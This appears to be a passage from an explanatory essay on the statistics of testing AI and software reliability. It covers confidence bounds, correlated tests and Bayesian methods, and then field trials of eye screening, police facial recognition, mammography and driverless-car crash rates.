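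The 95% describes the procedure. If many cities ran such tests and calculated such bounds, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. The 95% is not the probability that this detector meets its claim. That probability also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before anyone tested it.

### The zero-failure rule

If no test fails, only the first term of the sum remains, and the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and taking logarithms gives the number of tests that a claim needs:

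*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

Suppose the city wants to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. With *p* = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, so the detector has to find 2,995 randomly chosen pedestrians without a miss. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

A plan can also allow for a few failures. If it allows one miss, the city needs about 4,740 pedestrians to support the same claim, and if it allows two, about 6,290. The city has to choose the plan before the test. The zero-failure plan needs the fewest pedestrians, but it can fail a good detector. A detector that misses only 1 in 10,000 people, ten times better than the claim requires, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 2,995.

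The bound is weaker if the manufacturer can retake the test. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 5% of the time. If the manufacturer makes a trivial update after each failed test and tries again, the detector has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The city can limit this problem by counting every attempt. It also has to restart testing from zero after a real update, because testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021).

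### Failure rates too low to test

The zero-failure rule requires a lot of testing when failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. With *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

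That is the best case. Testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%, rather than just put an upper limit on it. The table gives the miles needed for deaths, injuries and crashes.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
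| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. They also note that the human benchmark, which was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, changes over time, so a car that matched human drivers in one decade might be worse than human drivers in the next.

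A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list about system safety, asked why anyone should stop at 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in just over five months. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads would be a product launch, and other road users would carry the risk while the evidence accumulated. Another contributor to the thread defended best-case calculations like RAND's as a check on optimism, because people still claim high levels of safety on far too little evidence.

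Aviation faced this problem much earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, the computer fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Such a strict requirement is not unreasonable, because an aircraft has many critical systems and even very rare failures add up across a fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that, at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

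Engineers can try to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have reached the reliability of their flight computer after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failure.

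Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day and a computer could test an input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.32 years. A vision network has some of this advantage, because a computer can replay a year of recordings in much less than a year. But Butler and Finelli add that someone or something must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once simulation lets testers run enormous numbers of cases, the main doubt is about the software that supplies the cases and the judge that scores them.

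By then, other writers often cited the pair for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The pair replied that they had never given one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing even at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

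To show that failures occur less than once in a given period, a tester needs about three such periods without a failure. If the traffic office will tolerate at most one missed pedestrian in ten years, it has to watch one crossing for about 30 years without a miss. Alternatively, it could watch 200 crossings for 55 days, provided that the crossings are alike and the weather in those 55 days is representative of the year.

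### When the tests depend on one another

Every calculation so far assumes independent tests. Suppose the manufacturer collects its 10,000 rain frames on 100 drives of 100 frames each. Frames from the same drive have the same weather, lens and streets, and often the same pedestrians. If the detector misses a woman with an umbrella in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two outcomes from the same drive, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* frames per drive, the correlation multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 10,000 frames are as informative as about 480 independent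 frames.

If none of the frames contained a miss, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%, because the sample is equivalent to only 480 independent frames. The manufacturer might claim a rate below 0.03%, but that would treat all 10,000 frames as independent. Filming more on each drive would hardly help, because 100 drives can never provide the equivalent of more than 100/0.2 = 500 independent frames. Adding drives would help more, and 10,000 drives with one frame each would provide 10,000 independent frames.

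Someone has to supply the value of ρ, and only a sample that contains failures gives any idea of how they cluster. A cautious tester can avoid choosing a value by treating each drive as a single test. One hundred drives without a miss then support the claim that the detector misses somebody on fewer than 3% of drives. This claim is weaker, but it needs no assumption about the frames within a drive. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, instead add a second unknown to the model, the probability that a run fails when the previous run has failed.

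### Getting more from a sample

Three techniques reach lower failure rates, or stronger claims, than plain counting would allow. Each needs something in exchange.

Multilevel splitting needs a score that measures how close the system came to failing. The detector's output can serve as this score, since the detector reports a pedestrian when the output is above 0.5. Suppose random noise in a particular frame makes the detector lose the pedestrian about one time in a billion, and a tester wants to estimate that rate. Plain sampling would take billions of runs. With splitting, the tester generates 1,000 noisy copies of the frame and keeps the 100 with the lowest outputs, which might all be below 0.93. The tester duplicates these and makes small random changes to them, rejecting any change that raises the output above 0.93 and choosing the changes so that the copies still follow the original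 noise distribution. The tester then repeats the process with the lowest tenth of the new batch, which might all be below 0.88, and continues until the threshold reaches 0.5. If this takes nine rounds, and a tenth of the copies pass each level, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. At ten changes per copy, the search takes about 90,000 runs.

Stefan Webb and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in 2019, and ISO/IEC cite their work in the draft of Part 3. Under the draft, testers set a critical probability beforehand and compare the estimate with it. The estimate comes out too low if failures lie in an isolated region that the small changes never reach. The method also measures the chance of failure only under the noise the tester programmed, and random pixel noise does not closely resemble rain.

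Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a precise footing in 2019, turns sampling into a guarantee against attackers. The tester adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Call the probability of the most common answer *p*ₐ. An attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them land where the network gives a different answer. In the worst case, a shift of length *r* lowers the probability from *p*ₐ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − *r*/σ), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so no alteration shorter than

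*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ)

can change it.

Nobody knows *p*ₐ exactly, so the tester uses a lower Clopper–Pearson bound instead. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian in 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, with σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the procedure is allowed at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, the bound on *p*ₐ is about 0.989 and the radius *R* about 0.57. Even if the detector reported a pedestrian in all 100,000 copies, the radius would be only 0.95, because the zero-failure rule limits how high the bound can be after 100,000 successes.

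A radius of 0.57 is small for a large picture. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, so changing every pixel in a million-pixel image by 0.0006 is enough to leave the certified region. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so the city would have to run the network thousands of times on every frame, and the majority can be wrong. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish robustness against deliberate attacks from robustness against unintended changes such as blur, snow and poor light. Smoothing mainly helps with attacks, but the city is more concerned about weather.

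The last technique uses what people know before the test. A manufacturer that has checked its detector in simulation and added a simple backup system already knows something about the likely failure rate. Bayesian statistics can use such knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference that needs much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real system. Many priors fit those statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

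If no failures occur, the least favourable prior is easy to picture. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above the claimed bound *p*, where a bad system has the best chance of passing. After *n* successes, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem, with the goal that the cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, more than the 275 million in the RAND report. For the pedestrian detector, with a claim of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 10,000, the same formula gives 830 pedestrians for the confident assessor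 and 5,710 for the doubtful one, instead of 2,995.

The prior confidence is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. But the assessor has to state it openly, so a critic can substitute a different value and see how the result changes. The method also limits overoptimistic claims, since no amount of successful testing can support a claim better than the goal ε.

A calculation meant to be cautious can turn out optimistic when the log doesn't record the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a driverless car's monitor, which decides whether to intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene, but some logs record only that it failed. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor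 who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that an error occurred. The first assessor must consider that a good monitor might almost never make that type of error, in which case seeing one is strong evidence of a bad monitor. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes that type of error, no number of correct decisions will restore the confidence. A log at the crossing should therefore record missed pedestrians separately from false alarms.

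Salako and Muhammad also tested what happens when the assessor doubts that the outcomes are independent. Every further success raises confidence if the assessor has no doubt, but with even a little doubt, the worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as the run without failures grows longer. One would also expect a very long run without failures from a mediocre monitor that has only operated in easy conditions.

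### Changed conditions

A confidence bound covers only the population from which the tester drew the sample, but robustness is about what happens when conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is.

Evidence from one environment can reduce the testing needed in another, but the reduction depends on how confident the assessor is that the system is at least as safe there. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death and is about to move to city B. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in B, it needs no further testing there. At 99% confidence, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than city A required from scratch.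 B can require more miles than A because the assessor began in A with 90% confidence that the car met its engineering goal, but has no direct belief about its safety in B, only the weaker belief that it is no less safe there than in A.

A better reply to the objection is to sample within each condition. The city lists the conditions that matter, such as heavy rain, dusk and a dirty lens, and draws a separate random sample in each. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 similarly requires testers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold and to justify how they divided it up. Separate results also let the city work out the overall miss rate without another test when the mix of conditions changes. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 4% in rain, it misses 1.6% overall when a fifth of pedestrians cross in the rain, and 2.8% in a month when three fifths do.

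If the city reports a 95% bound for each of the twelve conditions, the chance that an unlucky sample makes at least one bound wrong can be as high as 46%. The usual correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of conditions. With α = 0.05/12, the zero-failure rule requires 5,478 pedestrians in each condition instead of 2,995, or nearly 66,000 in all.

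A city that claims only that the detector meets the standard in all twelve conditions doesn't need the correction. That claim is wrong only if the detector falls short in at least one condition and still passes the test there, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 people in every condition has less than a 3% chance of passing all twelve tests if each uses 2,995 pedestrians and allows no misses. To avoid rejecting nearly every good detector, the city would have to use larger samples and allow a few misses.

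Conditions can also occur together. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) measured how often networks still recognised traffic signs after changes to the image, counting an image as robust only if no tested version of the change produced a wrong label. The score was 94.7% when they shifted the signs and 93.0% when they rescaled them. If the two weaknesses had affected images independently, the score for both changes together would have been about 88%, but it was 85.5%. So a city can't reliably predict how a network will perform on a rainy evening by multiplying its results for rain and dusk. Twelve conditions form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, far too many to sample in full. ISO/IEC ask for tests of "meaningful combinations", so someone has to decide which combinations are meaningful.

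Testers also cannot deliberately sample a condition that nobody listed. A random sample of ordinary operation does include unlisted conditions, but only in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 100,000 carries a mattress overhead and the detector misses every one. A sample of 2,995 pedestrians has a 3% chance of including such a person. The bound of 1 in 1,000 on the overall miss rate may still be correct even though the detector misses every mattress carrier, because they add only a thousandth of a percentage point to that rate. A sample from this year cannot include later changes, such as new street lighting next spring.

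### The choices left to people

Before the city can use any of these formulas, it has to choose the population. It could count frames or pedestrians, and the difference is large. If the camera takes ten frames a second, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 frames means the detector loses a pedestrian about once every 100 seconds that someone is on the road, though perhaps only for a tenth of a second. The city also has to decide whether to include the night of the street festival, and how long last year's pedestrians will represent future ones. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant software updates or changes of environment.

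Testers also have to define a failure, and some cases are hard to classify under any definition. If the system holds the cars at red because a boy is running towards the kerb, and he stops, nobody can observe whether he would have stopped anyway. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with a monitor that brakes, where a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Testers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the model they use. The confidence bound is calculated as if the resulting labels were correct, so it doesn't account for mistakes in them.

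The city must also choose a confidence level. According to Kalra and Paddock, 95% and 99% are common, but the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. To establish a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the city needs 693 pedestrians at 50% confidence and 4,603 at 99%.

The acceptable miss rate of one in 1,000 is only a convenient example. If 2,000 people use the crossing every day, that rate allows the detector to miss two of them daily, so it is less strict than it sounds.

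## Field trials

Testers can replay a year of recordings to count the pedestrians that the detector misses, but the people in those recordings can't react to the detector. In a field trial, pedestrians might learn within a month that the cars always stop for them and start stepping off the kerb without looking, or the maintenance crew might switch the system off after a week of false alarms. A field trial also tests the equipment as the contractor installed it, in surroundings that nobody thought to simulate, and may include a few events too unusual for anyone to have anticipated.

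Testers have less control in a field trial than in a laboratory. They can produce heavy rain in a laboratory whenever they need it, but a trial run in a dry November provides no evidence about rain. Several things also change at once on a street, so testers may see that something went wrong without being able to tell why.

How much a field trial can establish depends mainly on its design. If near misses fall by a third in the month after the city installs the detector, the cause may be that the school holidays started, so the city needs to know what would have happened without the detector. If it has 20 similar crossings, it can install detectors at ten chosen at random and compare the two groups over the same weeks. It should define a near miss in the testing protocol, then count every pedestrian and record every near miss, because the incidents that staff choose to report are a biased selection.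 The people who classify the recordings should not work for the manufacturer and, if possible, should not know which crossings had the detector.

### Eye screening in Thailand

A trial meant to find out what goes wrong can do without most of these features. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness, but only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses therefore photograph the back of patients' eyes to look for early signs of damage. Google developed a neural network that reads these photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used it.

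Many of the photographs were too poor for the software to grade. A laboratory test can easily miss this problem, because its dataset may contain only good photographs. If a network cannot grade a fifth of patients' photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of patients.

The study had no comparison group, and much of its evidence came from interviews, which are subjective. But anyone with the files can rerun the software to check whether it can grade a photograph. Google was studying its own product, which would be a good reason to suspect flattering findings, but these were not flattering. Beede and colleagues also report that the nurses differed in how well they could assess the photographs themselves, which made the human baseline uncertain.

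*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a different kind of trial, which estimated the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The researchers registered the study and compared the system's results with a reference standard set by retina specialists. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. It gave its results while patients were being screened, and a regional specialist checked every image as a precaution. Patients could be referred because their images were ungradable, so poor photographs added to the clinics' workload and were still counted.

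### Four error rates from six days in London

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition on the street. Software compared the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist and alerted officers when it found a match. Officers in a control room decided whether the match looked credible, and if so, colleagues on the street tried to stop the person and check their identity. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched this process on the last six trial days for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

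Of the 42 alerts that could be analysed, the control room rejected 16 and acted on the other 26. Four of the people flagged in those 26 alerts disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the alert was wrong for 14 of them and right for eight.

Newspapers reported that the police's facial recognition system was wrong four times out of five, while the police said its error rate was 0.1%. Thompson (2019) explains in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the police calculated this rate as a share of all the faces the system had processed. Two other error rates are possible. One uses the definition adopted by reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales, who counted an alert as false if the operators rejected it.

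| What the rate measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts among all faces processed | Not given | 0.1% |
| Alerts that the control room rejected | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Wrong people among those whom officers stopped | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that no identity check confirmed | 34 of 42 | 81% |

The 81% is an error rate only if every unchecked alert was wrong. Fussey and Murray claimed only that eight matches were verifiably correct, since nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose matches the control room rejected or the four who got away. If all 20 of those matches had been correct, the system would have been right 28 times out of 42. The share of correct alerts is therefore between 19% and 67%. Most of the rejected alerts were probably wrong, but the officers' judgement was poor evidence of that, because 14 of the 22 people they stopped after judging a match credible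 were the wrong person.

The 0.1% is consistent with the other rates because they measure different things. The 0.1% is the chance that the cameras wrongly flag a passer-by, while the other rates measure how likely an alert is to be right, which is what an officer who has just received one needs to know. Neither measure counts the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert, and on an ordinary street nobody knows how many there were.

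Fussey and Murray also found no clear research plan for the trial's non-technical aims, such as finding out whether the technology was useful to the police. The officers were testing a system and looking for suspects at the same time, and these purposes can conflict. In research, someone who avoids the camera is declining to take part, but a police officer may see the same behaviour as suspicious.

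### Volunteers in the crowd

To measure how many people a camera misses, testers have to know who walked past it. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, therefore recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies for film extras, with some police cadets for the younger ages (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). In July and August 2022, the volunteers mingled with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. After each walk past the cameras, someone scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge. The police watchlists did not include the volunteers, so no officer would stop them. The laboratory later replayed the video against a list that did include them, along with about 178,000 other faces.

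Over about 4,000 walks, the software recognised the volunteers 89% of the time. For a watchlist of 10,000 faces, Mansfield estimated a false-alert rate of about 1 in 6,000 passers-by, by taking the 12 false matches against the full list and scaling that number down in proportion to list size. All 12 came from only seven people, so the evidence is weaker than 4,000 independent walks would provide.

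The average hid some large differences. The software recognised 91% of volunteers when the street was fairly quiet and 85% when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera. On the busiest day, it recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked them from view. The pedestrian detector could similarly miss a child who crosses behind a group of adults.

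An unplanned failure occurred in Cardiff when the cameras malfunctioned on a 33 °C day. Staff replaced them with a single camera without making the usual adjustments, and recognition fell significantly because the faces in the new video were smaller and turned further from the camera. The testers then changed the software's settings to accept such faces and replayed the video, which restored the earlier accuracy. A police force that didn't notice the problem would have had the lower accuracy. The testers also relaxed the settings for London, which raised the overall figure from 85% to 89% but slightly increased false matches. Mansfield reports both results, but the testers chose the settings behind the 89% after seeing how the software performed on the same video.

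The test had limits that more walks would not have removed. All five days were bright and sunny. The testers told volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, though many pedestrians do. No officers assessed the alerts, so the test left out one of the weakest parts of the earlier London trial. But the National Physical Laboratory (2026) kept the recordings and used them four years later to repeat the test with another company's software.

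Mansfield's two rates also explain how the police and their critics could disagree so widely. Suppose *N* people pass the cameras and *w* of them are on the watchlist. If the software recognises a share *t* of the people on the list and gives a false alert for a share *f* of everyone else, the share of alerts that are correct is

*wt* / (*wt* + (*N* − *w*)*f*).

On a day when 30,000 people walk down Oxford Street and ten of them are on the list, the software should produce about nine correct alerts and five false ones, so 64% of its alerts are correct. If only one of them is on the list, the software still produces five false alerts, and the share of correct alerts falls to 15%, even though its error rates are the same.

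Later deployments show the same effect at much lower error rates. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its system scanned more than three million faces in a year and gave ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. The deployments led to 962 arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) covers another force's trial, which scanned over 330,000 faces. The false-alert rate per face was again 0.0003%, but the system's only alert was false.

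Even when the average error rate is tiny, most of the errors can also fall on one group. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were black. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on who walked past the cameras. If black people made up half the crowd, software that was equally accurate for everyone would have about a 1 in 18 chance of producing eight or more false alerts for black people out of ten. If they made up a fifth, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. Mansfield had already found a significant imbalance when the software accepted weaker matches. At the loosest setting, 22 of the 33 volunteers with false matches were black, though black volunteers made only 29% of the walks.

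### A randomised trial of breast screening

None of these trials had a comparison group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their screening mammograms (breast X-rays) read either by two radiologists, as is standard in Sweden, or with AI support. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination, and helped them detect suspicious areas.

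Random assignment prevents systematic differences between groups, which careful observation cannot do. Women in the two groups attended the same screening programme over the same period, and chance decided which reading each of them got. If one group had more cancers or denser breasts, that could only be due to chance, which the confidence interval accounts for.

The researchers registered the trial and chose the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome in advance. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This outcome is demanding because a tumour that a radiologist overlooks still appears in later records. It also takes years to measure. Recruitment ended in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026.

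There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse, which the protocol defined as no more than 20% worse. AI support passed narrowly, because the top of the interval was 1.18 and the limit was 1.20. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes ratios above 1.

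The radiologists with AI support did find more cancers at screening. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% in their group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

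Radiologists used their judgement more than 100,000 times in this trial, whenever they looked at a mammogram. This did not make the result subjective in any damaging sense, because the radiologists were part of the system under test and the main outcome did not depend on their own opinion of how well they had done. Similarly, at the crossing, a maintenance worker who decides whether the lens looks clean is part of what the trial tests, but a technician who decides whether the detector missed someone is helping to measure the result.

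The trial provides some evidence of robustness, because the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. The gain did not appear for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The trial also cannot show what would happen with another country's X-ray machines, a different mix of patients or the next version of the software.

There is good reason to expect differences. Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies, with 1.2 million examinations, of how well AI reads mammograms by itself. They measured AUC, the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random mammogram with cancer than to one without. A useless system would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The average was 0.89, but they would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96. They concluded that a new programme can't rely on the average and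 needs to test the software locally. In Sweden, radiologists used the software and may catch some of its mistakes, so results with AI support could vary less, but a single trial can't show whether they do.

### Counting the crashes of driverless cars

Nobody has randomly assigned taxi trips to human and driverless cars on a large scale, so researchers must build a comparison group from crash records. The records are badly matched because American companies had to report even minor scrapes involving their driverless cars until the rules changed in 2025, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. A direct comparison would make the driverless cars look much worse than they are.

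The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, tried to correct for this. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and kept only real crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag inflated, but not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept 159 crashes, or 22%.

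Only Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, publishes the miles its cars drive. The researchers had records of 50 reportable crashes involving its competitor Cruise and ten involving another, Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. A company can therefore prevent others from calculating its crash rate by not publishing its mileage.

Waymo had 89 reportable crashes. A person was supervising the car in 25 of them. The other 64 happened over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same places was 4.06, about three times as high. If crashes are independent rare events, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate is 0.99 to 1.63. Chance hardly affects the human rate, which is based on 222 billion miles. Allowing for chance, Waymo's crash rate was between 60% and 76% lower than the human rate.

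That interval does not cover mistakes in deciding which crashes to keep, and the researchers' judgement clearly affected the result here. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 4.06 × 50 = 203 crashes. For Waymo's true rate to be that high, the researchers would have had to wrongly reject 139 driverless Waymo crashes, recognising fewer than one in three of those that belonged in the count. About 112 mistakes, all in Waymo's favour, would be enough for the interval to reach the human rate. This is arithmetically possible, since the researchers rejected 577 crashes across all companies, but the mistakes would have to be strangely lopsided. Misjudging a few dozen doubtful cases would change the 68% figure but not the conclusion.

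The comparison also holds for outcomes that leave less to interpretation. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, using data up to June 2026.

### The same cars in different cities

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates from its own data that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about three instead of 58). It says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone meaningfully, which is consistent with RAND's mileage calculation.

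These averages are impressive, but they combine cities with very different streets and drivers. The table compares the two sets of results city by city.

| City | IIHS: reportable crashes compared with humans, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's injury crashes compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
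| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | No result | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

The IIHS study found a 68% reduction in crashes overall, but a much smaller reduction in San Francisco and none in Austin. An Austin city council relying on the average would have expected far fewer crashes than the local data showed. Austin's figure came from relatively few miles and may have been bad luck. Waymo's later data from 21 million miles there looks much better.

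The San Francisco results are harder to explain. The city has the smallest reduction of the three larger samples in the IIHS study but the largest of the five cities in Waymo's data. The two analyses cover different periods and count different crashes, and Waymo's cars may have become better at avoiding injuries than minor damage. Waymo also adjusts its human baseline for where in each city its cars drive, which matters because its taxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where human drivers crash more often. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result for a single city can depend heavily on the choice of comparison.

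The percentage reductions measure robustness only indirectly, because they also depend on how well humans drive. Across the five cities, Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human baseline varies from 1.95 to 6.71. If robustness means maintaining a level of performance, the fairly steady rate in the third column is better evidence of it than any of the reductions.

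The reduction in crashes also varies by crash type. At human drivers' crash rates, Waymo's cars would have had 241 intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated, but they had 12, a reduction of 95%. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 57 and 34, a reduction of 41%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of the rear-end crashes were probably human drivers running into its cars, and better software can prevent only some of those.

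### Disputes about the baseline

Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records and raises the human crash rate to allow for this. Critics can object that this makes the human rate too high. Without the correction, the baseline falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, so the true correction may differ from city to city, but no plausible value would eliminate the reduction.

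The baseline also includes drunk drivers, drowsy drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo is better than a sober person in a new car. Waymo says that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the claims data doesn't separate out the sober drivers.

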